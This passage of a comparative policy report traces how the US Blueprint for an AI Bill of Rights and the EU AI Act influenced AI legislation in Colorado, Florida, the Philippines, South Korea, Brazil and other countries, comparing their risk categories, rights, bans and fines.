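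Legislators clearly read the Blueprint and found it useful as a draft, but by this point the only measures they had passed in its name were a resolution and one calling for a study. Not every state or local rule on algorithms drew on it. New York City enacted a law requiring bias audits of hiring software in 2021, the year before the Blueprint came out. The claim that the Blueprint had "a profound influence" on state and local rules therefore depends heavily on Colorado.

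### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 205, the first broad state law on AI systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about people's education, employment, lending, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. Companies that developed or used such systems would have to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies using them would also have to carry out impact assessments and tell people about the system. If a decision went against someone, the company would have to give reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and allow an appeal to a human where technically feasible. The state attorney general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue under it.

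Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination appears to derive from OSTP's. It referred to "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors" people on protected grounds. The important change was replacing OSTP's "unjustified" with "unlawful", which tied the definition to discrimination that other laws already prohibited. The definition could plausibly have reached Colorado through Connecticut. The Colorado bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, worked with legislators from other states in a group led by James Maroney of Connecticut, and the bill closely resembled Maroney's Senate Bill 2. Senate Bill 2 had grown out of the working group whose tasks included assessing the Blueprint.

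The Blueprint and Colorado's law both draw on a principle that American courts have recognized since 1971: an employment practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Colorado's legislators could have reached a similar rule without the Blueprint, so the law's wording is better evidence of borrowing than the principle behind it.

The act also resembled the AI Act. It focused on systems it labeled "high-risk" and imposed separate duties on developers and deployers, much as the EU does with providers and deployers. These two features are the more convincing signs of EU influence. The act's definition of an AI system was nearly identical to the EU's, but both could have come from the OECD. The word "deployer" is also weaker evidence, because OSTP used it in 2022, when the Commission's draft of the AI Act still had "user".

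Colorado's act left out much of the European model. It banned no type of AI outright, required no conformity assessment before sale, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Its central duty, to take "reasonable care", is a standard from American negligence law. The act was a civil rights law with some European structure, so it is hard to credit either the Blueprint or the AI Act alone.

Other states were slow to follow. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Texas legislators began with a broad bill on high-risk AI but passed a law under which discriminatory effects alone are not enough to prove a violation, which is nearly the opposite of what OSTP had recommended.

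Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. He objected in particular that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Technology companies and business groups also pressed for changes. Legislators could not agree on a new text in a special session in August 2025, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

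In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration considered burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that conflicted with federal policy. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Earlier that year, Trump had backed a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

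The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. According to the order, the ban might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The White House was now using "algorithmic discrimination", a phrase that began in an OSTP white paper, as an example of what it wanted to eliminate.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and any challenge would have had to succeed in court. Colorado's legislature acted first, repealing the act in May 2026 and reenacting it in narrower form weeks before the original was due to take effect. The federal threat may have added to the pressure, but it can't be the only reason, because Polis had asked for changes in 2024 and the legislature had already postponed the law once before Trump signed the order. Companies never had to comply with the 2024 version, whatever influence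 the Blueprint or the EU had on it.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

The Blueprint's title has lasted longer than its principles. In 2026 Florida's Senate voted 35 to 2 for Senate Bill 482, called the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights". Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, had asked for such a law. The similar name is not enough to count the bill as a success for the Blueprint.

The bill's contents were quite different from the Blueprint's, dealing mainly with chatbots and children. For example, a minor would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account with a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner. The bill was not organized around the five principles and had no equivalent of OSTP's rules on algorithmic discrimination. Its requirement to tell people when they are talking to a machine overlaps with the Blueprint's fourth principle, but by 2026 that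 idea was common in chatbot bills.

Florida also had a closer model for the name in its own "Parents' Bill of Rights", a law on schooling and healthcare enacted in 2021, the year before the Blueprint. American politicians have long used "bill of rights" for laws that protect patients, taxpayers or airline passengers. The House dropped the AI bill that session without passing it.

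## Did any other country or international body adopt the Blueprint's approach?

The closest known foreign copy of the Blueprint is in the Philippines, where legislators have put its five principles into several bills as an "AI Bill of Rights". None of those bills had become law by early December 2026. The United States promoted other documents abroad, most of which draw little from the Blueprint.

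### The Philippine bills

Philippine Representative Keith Micah Tan introduced House Bill 7913 on 2 May 2023, seven months after OSTP published the Blueprint. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation Act (HB 7913) including user/subject rights* records that the bill included rights for users. It would also have created a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in mid-2025, and representatives filed similar bills in the next Congress.

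One of these, House Bill 13, came from Martin Romualdez, then Speaker of the House, and two colleagues. Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025) gives its text. In an explanatory note, the sponsors credit Tan and Representative Juan Carlos Atayde with filing "this bill" in the previous Congress. At least some of the text comes from Tan. Its definition of AI, for example, matches one that law professor Emerson Bañez quoted from another of Tan's bills in UP College of Law's *AI has transformed from an interesting tech toy*.

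House Bills 2827 and 3195, also from the current Congress, list the same five rights as House Bill 13: protection from unsafe and ineffective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, a right to know and a right to remedy. Manila Bulletin's *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere* (2026) lists a sixth right in House Bill 2827, the right to appeal or contest an AI system's effects, which House Bill 13 includes under remedy. According to Menon's *Regulating Risk*, Senate Bill 852 of August 2025 would create both an AI Bill of Rights and a council, and its long title is nearly identical to House Bill 13's.

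Other Philippine bills use the same name for different sets of rights. The bill of rights in Policy Observatory's *HB 00057* covers transparency, redress, "data sovereignty" and protection from harmful systems. As with Florida's bill, the name alone is weak evidence that the drafters used the Blueprint.

### The copied wording

The evidence is much better for House Bill 13, whose five rights appear in the same order as the Blueprint's and repeat long passages of it almost word for word. The bill mostly changes "should" to "shall" and "automated systems" to "AI systems", and cuts some of the more demanding parts.

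| Blueprint principle | Right in House Bill 13 | Example of shared wording | What the drafters left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Protection from unsafe and ineffective AI systems | "consultation from diverse communities, stakeholders, and domain experts" | The option of not deploying a system or withdrawing it |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Right against algorithmic discrimination | "protection against proxies for demographic features" | OSTP's definition, which covers unjustified "impacts" |
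| Data privacy | Right to privacy | "obfuscate user choice or burden users with defaults that are privacy invasive" | Stricter rules for sensitive domains; limits on surveillance |
| Notice and explanation | Right to know | "generally accessible plain language documentation" | The requirement that explanations be valid |
| Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | Right to remedy | "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate" | Training for operators; human consideration before high-risk decisions |

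Two editing slips in House Bill 13 make coincidence even less likely. OSTP's list of protected characteristics includes "pregnancy, childbirth, and related medical conditions". The bill's list of prohibited grounds for discrimination includes "ethnicity, sex, related medical conditions, gender identity". Someone evidently deleted pregnancy and childbirth but kept "related medical conditions", so the phrase no longer refers to anything. The bill's right to remedy also provides for human help if "an automated system" fails, but the bill never defines this term, which is OSTP's.

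The Philippine bill's drafters also used other foreign texts. Five of the bill's six general principles have the same headings as the OECD's principles, and its ban on manipulation closely follows the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Both provisions cover techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness to "materially distort" behavior in a way likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". EU legislators later changed "physical or psychological harm" to "significant harm", so the drafters probably worked from an earlier version of the Act.

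The explanatory note credits none of these sources. It presents the bill of rights as a way to protect Filipinos from the potential harms of AI. The sponsors of House Bill 2827 likewise describe their bill as support for President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s national AI strategy. They may have wanted a homegrown measure, or they may not have known where the wording came from, since legislators can refile an old bill without researching its origins.

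### What House Bill 13 added

House Bill 13 would have put much of OSTP's voluntary text into law and created two bodies to apply it. A council would have advised on policy and written rules against harmful uses. An Artificial Intelligence Board of six senior officials would have supervised companies, inspected their premises and records, appointed auditors to examine algorithms, and imposed fines.

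The rights would still have been harder to enforce than the bans. The bill sets prison terms of six months to six years, but only for prohibited uses such as manipulation, social scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. A company that failed to explain a decision would face whatever fine the board chose to impose, and the bill gives no amounts. The board would also have to act unanimously, so any of its six members could block a penalty.

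House Bill 13 would give individuals one advantage that the Blueprint lacked, by requiring anyone interpreting an unclear provision to favor the general public.

The bill also goes beyond the Blueprint on jobs. Workers made redundant by AI would receive one month's pay for each year of service, with a minimum of one month's pay, and the labor department would have to help them find new work.

### The merged bill and its prospects

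A working group of the House committee on information technology has since combined the competing proposals (26 bills, three resolutions and a speech) into a substitute bill, which the group's chair, Javier Miguel Benitez, presented in June 2026. The Manila Times (2026) reports that the substitute keeps a bill of rights for every AI user. Benitez said the drafters had compared international frameworks but had not copied them. His description does not fit House Bill 13, whatever the substitute's final wording.

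The substitute still has recognizable parts of the Blueprint. *Shaping the Blueprint* (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026) describes a right to know about an automated decision, to receive an explanation a layperson can understand, to contest the outcome and to have a human review it. A separate right to remedy includes opting out and "fallback mechanisms".

The bill's rules for enforcing those rights look much more European. It classifies AI systems as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. High-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education, biometrics and financial services, would need registration and a conformity assessment. The bill adds at least one local concern, disaster warning, to the high-risk list. A new Philippine AI Commission would enforce the law, with fines of ₱100,000 to ₱10 million and prison terms of up to twelve years. The maximum fine is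 worth less than $200,000, a small sum for a global technology company, but the AI Act itself does not impose prison terms.

Florano and colleagues also polled participants at a forum at the University of the Philippines in May 2026. Of the 35 people who answered a question about the right to an explanation, 30 wanted the law to define that right's minimum elements. Participants were more divided over which department should house the regulator. These were small groups of people who had chosen to attend, so the poll is weak evidence of what Filipinos in general think, but it does show support for the right to an explanation among those following the bill closely.

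According to *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), more of the bill's provisions deal with building AI than with restricting it, so the bill is not mainly about rights. The provisions on building AI include computing access for researchers and support for small businesses. The working group discussed the bill again on 13 July 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the House is also considering House Bill 9582, which would instead place a regulator under the science department.

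Before Congress had settled these questions, President Marcos signed an executive order on 12 November 2026 that adopts a national AI governance framework and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council, as Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) reports. The council reports directly to him and coordinates the government's work on AI. It is separate from the council in House Bill 13, and the order does not enact the bill of rights.

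### A citation is not an adoption

In their August 2026 Manila Bulletin column, *From principles to practice*, Ferrer and Tupaz (2026) agreed with the five rights in Philippine House Bills 2827 and 3195 but called AI bills "rich in rights but poor in mechanisms". They warned that the Philippines has a long tradition of well-written laws that go unenforced. They cited the Blueprint and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as rights-based efforts that failed to gain traction because rights alone do not settle who will enforce them or how.

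That argument fits the Blueprint better than the Canadian bill. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) describes Canada's proposal as a risk-based framework with binding requirements for high-impact systems and criminal provisions. The bill failed despite these mechanisms. The argument also applies less to the substitute bill, which has a regulator, assessments and fixed penalties. However, those would help only if the new commission had enough money and staff, and the column's point about unenforced laws would apply to that bill too.

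House Bill 13 copies much of the Blueprint's text without naming it, so a search for foreign documents that mention the Blueprint would miss the bill. The same search would find Ferrer and Tupaz's column, even though the column treats the Blueprint as a warning.

### What the United States promoted abroad

The US government never campaigned for other countries to copy the Blueprint. The Blueprint's disclaimer left American negotiators free to take a different position, and they focused on four other texts, only one of which is a treaty.

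The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions: setting up policies and responsibilities ("govern"), identifying a system's context and risks ("map"), testing and tracking those risks ("measure"), and deciding what to do about them ("manage"). The framework covers some of the same concerns as the Blueprint, including safety, privacy, explanation and harmful bias, but it is written for managers and does not set out what people affected by AI can expect.

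NIST did not derive its framework from the Blueprint. Congress had called for it in a law passed before Biden took office, and NIST published two drafts in 2022 before the Blueprint appeared. NIST later issued a table matching the framework's goals to those of the Blueprint, the OECD principles and the draft AI Act. The table shows that the documents overlap, but the overlap is not evidence that NIST borrowed from the Blueprint.

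Several governments have used the NIST framework. Singapore worked with NIST in 2023 to match the framework to AI Verify, its testing toolkit, and Japan did the same for its business guidelines in 2024. These comparisons, known as crosswalks, let companies reuse work done under one system to satisfy another, but they do not show how many companies do so. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 is stronger evidence of influence because it was deliberately aligned with the NIST framework and an ISO standard. All three examples concern voluntary guidance, not binding law.

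The Trump administration has kept the framework, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from it. DEI is the closest of the three to the Blueprint's concern with discrimination.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, has less in common with the Blueprint. It lists eleven voluntary actions for organizations developing the most advanced AI systems, such as testing models before release, securing them against theft, reporting their limits, and helping users identify AI-generated content. G7 governments said it built on the OECD principles. Its closest American precedent is the set of promises the White House obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, which also emphasized testing, security and watermarks. The code has nothing like the Blueprint's human alternative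 for, say, a person refused a loan by software.

The UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 is the international text most likely to show the Blueprint's influence. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It is not binding and does not cover military AI. Most of it concerns development and access to technology, but one passage encourages countries to promote notice and explanation for people affected by automated decisions, along with human review and, where appropriate, human alternatives.

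That passage combines the Blueprint's fourth and fifth principles, including the qualifier "where appropriate". The timing is also consistent with the Blueprint's influence, since OMB issued its memorandum, based partly on the Blueprint, only a week later. But the resolution does not cite the Blueprint, and negotiators could have taken notice, explanation and human review from the GDPR or the OECD principles. American drafters probably had the Blueprint's ideas in mind, but the text alone is not proof.

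The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law would go further because it binds the countries that ratify it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and the United States took part in the negotiations as an observer. Countries that join must protect equality and privacy, provide remedies for human rights violations, and ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with AI. These duties overlap with the Blueprint, but they also rest on decades of European human rights law. The negotiators took their definition of an AI system from the OECD.

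The Blueprint addressed its principles to both businesses and government, but US negotiators on the Council of Europe's AI convention pressed for a treaty that would not automatically apply to the private sector. The final text covers public authorities and companies acting for them, lets each country choose how to address risks from other companies, and exempts national security activities. The convention may still shape some national laws, since Switzerland has chosen it as a basis for its own AI rules.

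The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024 but has not ratified it, which would require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Trump administration has shown little interest in such agreements. In its 2025 action plan, it accused international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, of too often favoring burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and director of the office that published the Blueprint (OSTP), told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

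## Which countries have modeled their laws on the EU AI Act?

No country outside Europe has adopted the AI Act in full. South Korea, Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have enacted AI rules that use parts of it, and the main provisions of all four took effect between January and March 2026. Brazil's bill follows the Act more closely, but it was still in the lower house of Congress in November 2026. A similar Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, and several other wealthy democracies decided against a general AI law like the EU's.

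### Neighbors that take over the whole Act

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are outside the EU but belong to its single market through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA). A single-market law takes effect in these countries only after a joint committee adds it to the agreement and they implement it in national law, as they did with the GDPR in 2018. Anda Bologa, a researcher at CEPA, reports that Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its domestic law. The Norwegian government released a draft for consultation in June 2025.

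Once Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway finish adopting the EU AI Act, they will have copied it more fully than any other countries outside the EU. But they agreed in the 1990s to follow single-market rules on which they have no vote, so their adoption of the Act is poor evidence that it persuaded anyone.

Candidates for EU membership must bring their laws into line with the EU's before they join, so Albania and Serbia will need to adopt the AI Act regardless of their legislators' views on it. Ukraine, also a candidate, has a roadmap that its digital ministry published in October 2023. It starts with voluntary tools for companies and ends with a law modeled on the Act.

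Türkiye is also a candidate, but its membership talks have been frozen since 2018. The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists Türkiye, Morocco and Peru as countries whose legislation the AI Act has influenced. One Turkish bill, from June 2024, would set fines of up to 35 million lira or 7% of turnover for banned uses of AI, and up to 15 million lira or 3% for other violations. The bill copied these figures from the AI Act, replacing euros with lira. At the exchange rate of the time, 35 million lira was worth about €1 million.

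The Turkish bill's lowest fine, for providing false information, was 7.5 million lira or 1.5% of turnover. EU negotiators had agreed on 1.5% in their provisional deal of December 2023, but the final Act has 1%. The Turkish drafters probably worked from a summary of the deal, much as the Philippine drafters used an early version of the Act.

### Brazil's Bill 2338

A commission of jurists wrote the first version of Brazil's AI bill in 2022, while the EU was still debating the AI Act. The Brazilian Senate approved an amended text in December 2024. The Inter-Parliamentary Union calls the bill "inspired by the EU AI Act". A comparison of the two supports that description, though several Brazilian provisions have local origins.

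The risk categories are the part that most resembles the EU AI Act. The Senate's text bans systems of "excessive risk", regulates high-risk ones, and places few duties on most others. Its high-risk list includes many of the same areas as the EU's Annex III, including critical infrastructure, education, hiring, essential services, justice, policing and border control. It also includes self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis, which the EU regulates mainly through its product laws. Shortly before the vote, senators removed social media algorithms from the list. Bologa reports that industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions.

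The bans also overlap heavily with the EU's. They cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, predicting crime from personality traits, and social scoring by public bodies. Police could use live facial recognition in public only under listed exceptions. The Senate added autonomous weapons to the bans, which the AI Act does not prohibit. It treated emotion recognition as high-risk, whereas the EU prohibits it in workplaces and schools.

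Before releasing a high-risk system, the responsible developer or deployer would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets. The bill is stricter on this point than the EU AI Act, which requires a fundamental rights assessment only from certain deployers and has them send the results to a regulator.

Brazil's senators also gave individuals more rights than the AI Act does. People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. The AI Act contains only the first of these rights. The other two resemble the Blueprint's fifth principle, but the senators could have drawn on Brazil's own 2018 data protection law, which already lets people request a review of automated decisions.

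The penalties also follow Brazil's data protection law. A company could be fined up to 2% of its group's turnover in Brazil, with a limit of 50 million reais (about €8 million) per violation. The EU AI Act's fines for large companies are based on worldwide turnover and have no fixed limit in euros, so a multinational would risk far less in Brazil.

One of the most disputed provisions of Brazil's AI bill has no close European equivalent. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) explains that the bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, but does not require them to pay rights holders.

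The bill has moved slowly since the Senate vote. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee in May 2025 and held months of hearings. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still writing their own version and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). If the deputies amend the bill, it must go back to the Senate, which is why he wanted a deal beforehand. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July the vote had slipped until after the October elections. According to Caldero's article of 5 November, the bill was still in the Chamber.

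In June 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved a narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers. It would require transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data, and audits for algorithmic discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). These duties resemble the Blueprint more than the AI Act, but none is distinctive enough to trace to the Blueprint.

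### Canada's lapsed bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, fourteen months after the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act. As in the AI Act, most duties applied to one group of systems, which the Canadian bill called "high-impact". The maximum fines would have been C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue.

The Canadian text was much less detailed than the European one. It left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and the government proposed a list of uses only in 2023, after complaints. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. Canada has not replaced it, and in February 2026 members of a House of Commons committee were still asking the minister for AI what kind of rules the government intended.

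South Korean legislators used the term "high-risk AI" until November 2024, when they changed it to "high-impact AI". Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the new term to Canada's bill, which lapsed about six weeks after the change.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It was the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's, and the first to apply in full.

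Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, says the South Korean government modeled the law on the AI Act "with reduced stringency". The Ministry of Science and ICT asked for his advice immediately after the Commission published its proposal in 2021, and he advised against imitating it. He later chaired a group whose draft became the prototype for planned amendments. His account of the borrowing is therefore close to first-hand, but he has long opposed the EU model, so his claim that the ministry chose it partly to gain power over other agencies deserves more caution.

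The EU supplied a design for South Korea's AI law, but the government had already put such a law on its agenda in December 2019, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. One early bill reached the Assembly on 1 July 2021, ten weeks after the Commission's proposal. Civic groups then pressed for stronger European-style safeguards. Together with the national human rights commission, they forced the removal of a clause that would have required regulators to allow new AI first and regulate it later.

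#### Which systems the law covers

The Korean law has separate rules for high-impact AI, generative AI and very large models. A system is high-impact if it is used in a listed area and could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas. Many match the EU's, such as hiring, loans, student assessment, public services and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. The Korean list also has separate entries for nuclear safety and drinking water, but none for migration or the courts. The president can add areas by decree, a power the European Commission lacks.

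The same translation defines an AI system as one that "infers results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions", with varying autonomy and adaptability. This is very close to the AI Act's definition, but the wording could equally come from the OECD's.

The ministry's guidelines narrow the high-impact category considerably. Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that, in many sectors, a system usually falls outside the category if a person with real authority reviews the output and makes the final decision. A reviewer who merely approves the system's choice does not count. The EU's high-risk category is harder to avoid, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however carefully a human checks it.

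South Korea's threshold for very large models is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. The rules apply only if the model is also state of the art and capable of widespread harm. Its developer must manage risks throughout the model's life and, under the guidelines, report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours.

#### Duties before release

A company must work out before release whether its system is high-impact and record its reasoning. If it is unsure, it can ask the ministry, though the answer does not bind a court. High-impact status brings five duties:

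- a plan for managing risks;
- a plan for explaining the system's results, as far as that is technically possible;
- measures to protect users;
- human supervision;
- records of all this, which the company must keep for five years.

These Korean requirements correspond to much of what the AI Act requires of providers. Korea's law is more open in one respect, since companies must publish the main points of their risk, explanation and user protection plans on their websites. It is much weaker on impact assessments, which companies need only "make efforts" to carry out. A company that has already completed the EU's fundamental rights assessment can reuse it in Korea.

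Korean law requires no outside audit, and EU law requires no outside assessor for most Annex III systems, so the difference is smaller than Bologa's treatment of it as central suggests. Unlike the EU, Korea doesn't require companies to sign a declaration of conformity or attach a CE mark. A Korean company keeps its file and hands it over if the ministry asks.

#### No bans and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act bans no use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) compares this with the eight prohibitions then in the EU AI Act, and the Ministry of Science and ICT's list of articles (2026) still has no heading for prohibited practices. Civic groups had asked for bans, but legislators wrote 17 articles on developing AI technology and business and ten on ethics and trust.

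The largest fine is ₩30 million, or about €21,000. It applies to companies that fail to tell users in advance about the AI, fail to appoint a required representative in Korea, or disobey an order from the ministry. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) also lists refusing an inspection. A company that neglects its risk management would first be ordered to correct the problem and would pay a fine only if it ignored the order. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for neglecting its risk management.

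The ministry also promised not to impose fines for the first year, which runs until January 2027, but it can already inspect companies and order changes. For a large firm, an order to suspend a service could cost far more than the fine.

#### Whom the law protects

The AI Act separates providers from deployers and protects the people a system affects. Korean legislators distinguished companies that develop AI from those that use it to offer products or services, but placed most duties on a single category of "AI business operators" that includes both. They also gave several of the protections to "users". Park objects that a person evaluated by an AI system may not be using it. The ministry's rules then treated many business customers as users, so a developer may have to protect a large company that has more control over the system than the developer does.

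At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and that South Korea's AI Basic Act therefore does not apply to it. The bank would then not even have to tell applicants about the software. Kang did not endorse this argument and wanted the government to rule it out (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Participants also questioned whether insurance pricing and automated investing count as high-impact.

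Lawyers disagree on the answer. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim says companies need not give notice of AI they use only for internal business. Eichen thinks the duty probably applies when a company uses high-impact AI to deliver a service. The question would hardly arise under the EU AI Act, because a bank that uses AI for credit scoring is a deployer whether it built or bought the system.

In its AI action plan, completed in February 2026, the government directs the ministry to amend the law. Some changes took effect on 21 July, but 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) describes them as measures to encourage public bodies to buy AI and to help people who struggle to use it. Companies were still complaining that the definition of high-impact AI was unclear. In November the presidential AI council decided that ministries should amend existing laws, including this one, before proposing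 new AI laws, except in defense and security, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

| | EU AI Act | Brazil (Senate text) | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Prohibited, high-risk, transparency duties only, minimal risk; general-purpose models | Excessive risk, high risk, other systems; general-purpose and generative AI | High-impact AI, generative AI, very large models |
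| Before release | Risk management, testing, technical file, conformity assessment, usually registration | Algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems, with published conclusions | Self-classification and five duties for high-impact AI; no outside audit |
| Bans | Ten, including two added in 2026 | Shorter list, plus autonomous weapons | None |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to about €8 million per violation | About €21,000 |

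### Peru, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Chile

Peru enacted Law 31814 in July 2023, a year before the AI Act was final. The law consists mostly of principles and plans to promote AI, though one principle calls for security standards based on risk. A decree of September 2025 moved Peru's rules closer to the EU model by listing prohibited and high-risk uses. The decree took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as the Korean law, and introduces duties in stages by sector. CEPA counted two Peruvian AI laws that echo the EU's approach and 17 further bills, but reported analysts' warnings that the country lacks the means to supervise them.

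Vietnam put AI provisions into a law on the digital technology industry in June 2025, then replaced them on 10 December with a separate AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026. The new law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and gives separate duties to developers, providers and deployers. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use, which South Korea's law does not require. Legislators left the size of fines to the government instead of copying the EU's scale.

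Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, has the bans most similar to the EU's. It prohibits subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring, and restricts live biometric identification in public. It also bans reading people's emotions without their consent, while the EU's ban covers workplaces and education regardless of consent. This much overlap is strong evidence that the drafters borrowed from the EU Act, though they might have thought of one or two of the bans independently. The law also has three levels of risk but, unlike the EU Act, does not link fines to worldwide turnover.

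Chile could join this group. Greenleaf uses its Congress as his example of a legislature emulating the AI Act. The government's bill of May 2024 sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans those at the highest level. The Chamber of Deputies redefined the risk categories, passed the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Colombia and Mexico have several AI bills before their legislatures, including a Colombian one that classifies systems by risk.

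### Countries that chose another route

The British government explicitly rejected the EU's approach. Its 2023 white paper, which Park quotes, says it will not "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies" and leaves existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) describes the British approach as light on compliance compared with the EU's. The government's later AI plan focuses on growth and data centers.

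Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it promotes AI research and use through government guidance and contains no penalties. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks, including one for generative AI. India's November 2025 guidelines conclude that existing laws are enough for now.

Australia considered rules closer to the EU's but decided against them. In September 2024 its government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, and a Senate committee recommended legislation that November. The government dropped the idea in its National AI Plan of December 2025, choosing to rely on existing laws. New Zealand also relies on its consumer and data protection laws.

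Switzerland has many trade ties with the EU but is not part of the EEA, so it could choose whether to adopt the AI Act. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible. It planned to finish a draft bill by the end of 2026. Bologa notes that Swiss officials want rules compatible with the EU's but without the full set of requirements.

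China regulates AI heavily, but through separate rules for different applications. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, more than two years before the AI Act entered into force, and it later added rules on deepfakes, generative AI and labeling.

### How many followers does the Act have?

Published counts disagree, mostly because they measure different things. Bologa found "only Canada and Brazil" drafting similar frameworks, with Peru standing out among countries that had already legislated. She mentions a study of her own but doesn't give her criteria for similarity or list the countries she examined. She also describes Canada's bill as pending, though it had already lapsed, and says the AI Act entered into force in June 2024 instead of on 1 August. She was right that few countries had copied the Act closely, but her list is out of date because her article predates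 the Vietnamese and Kazakh laws and Peru's decree.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union tracks AI work in 68 countries using information from parliaments. Its tracker is useful for following bills, but it has no criteria for judging influence, and in May 2026 it too still described the Canadian bill as under discussion.

Park sorts countries by the form of their rules. He lists seven countries outside the EU and the United States that have enacted or are considering general AI laws: South Korea, Peru, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Vietnam. Only three had enacted one. He leaves out Kazakhstan. His list also doesn't show how many countries copied the EU, because a country can write a general AI law without doing so, and he does not compare all seven texts with the AI Act.

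*Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* credits the AI Act with more influence. Using doctrinal analysis, a close reading of legal texts and commentary, the study finds that some countries have adopted provisions of the Act and that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has used elements of it in policy documents. But the study selected China, the United States and ASEAN for comparison, so it cannot show how common copying is. ASEAN's documents are also not binding.

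A better count would compare individual provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum did for the Korean law. The Forum found that the Korean law and the EU AI Act both focus on high-risk uses but differ widely on bans and fines. NYCU, a university in Taiwan, notes that some of the Korean articles that resemble the EU's also resemble Canada's bill. Counting similar provisions can therefore still overstate the EU's direct influence.

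### Did the EU's delay change other countries' plans?

No government is known to have changed its AI law because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and most countries made their important decisions earlier or for other reasons.

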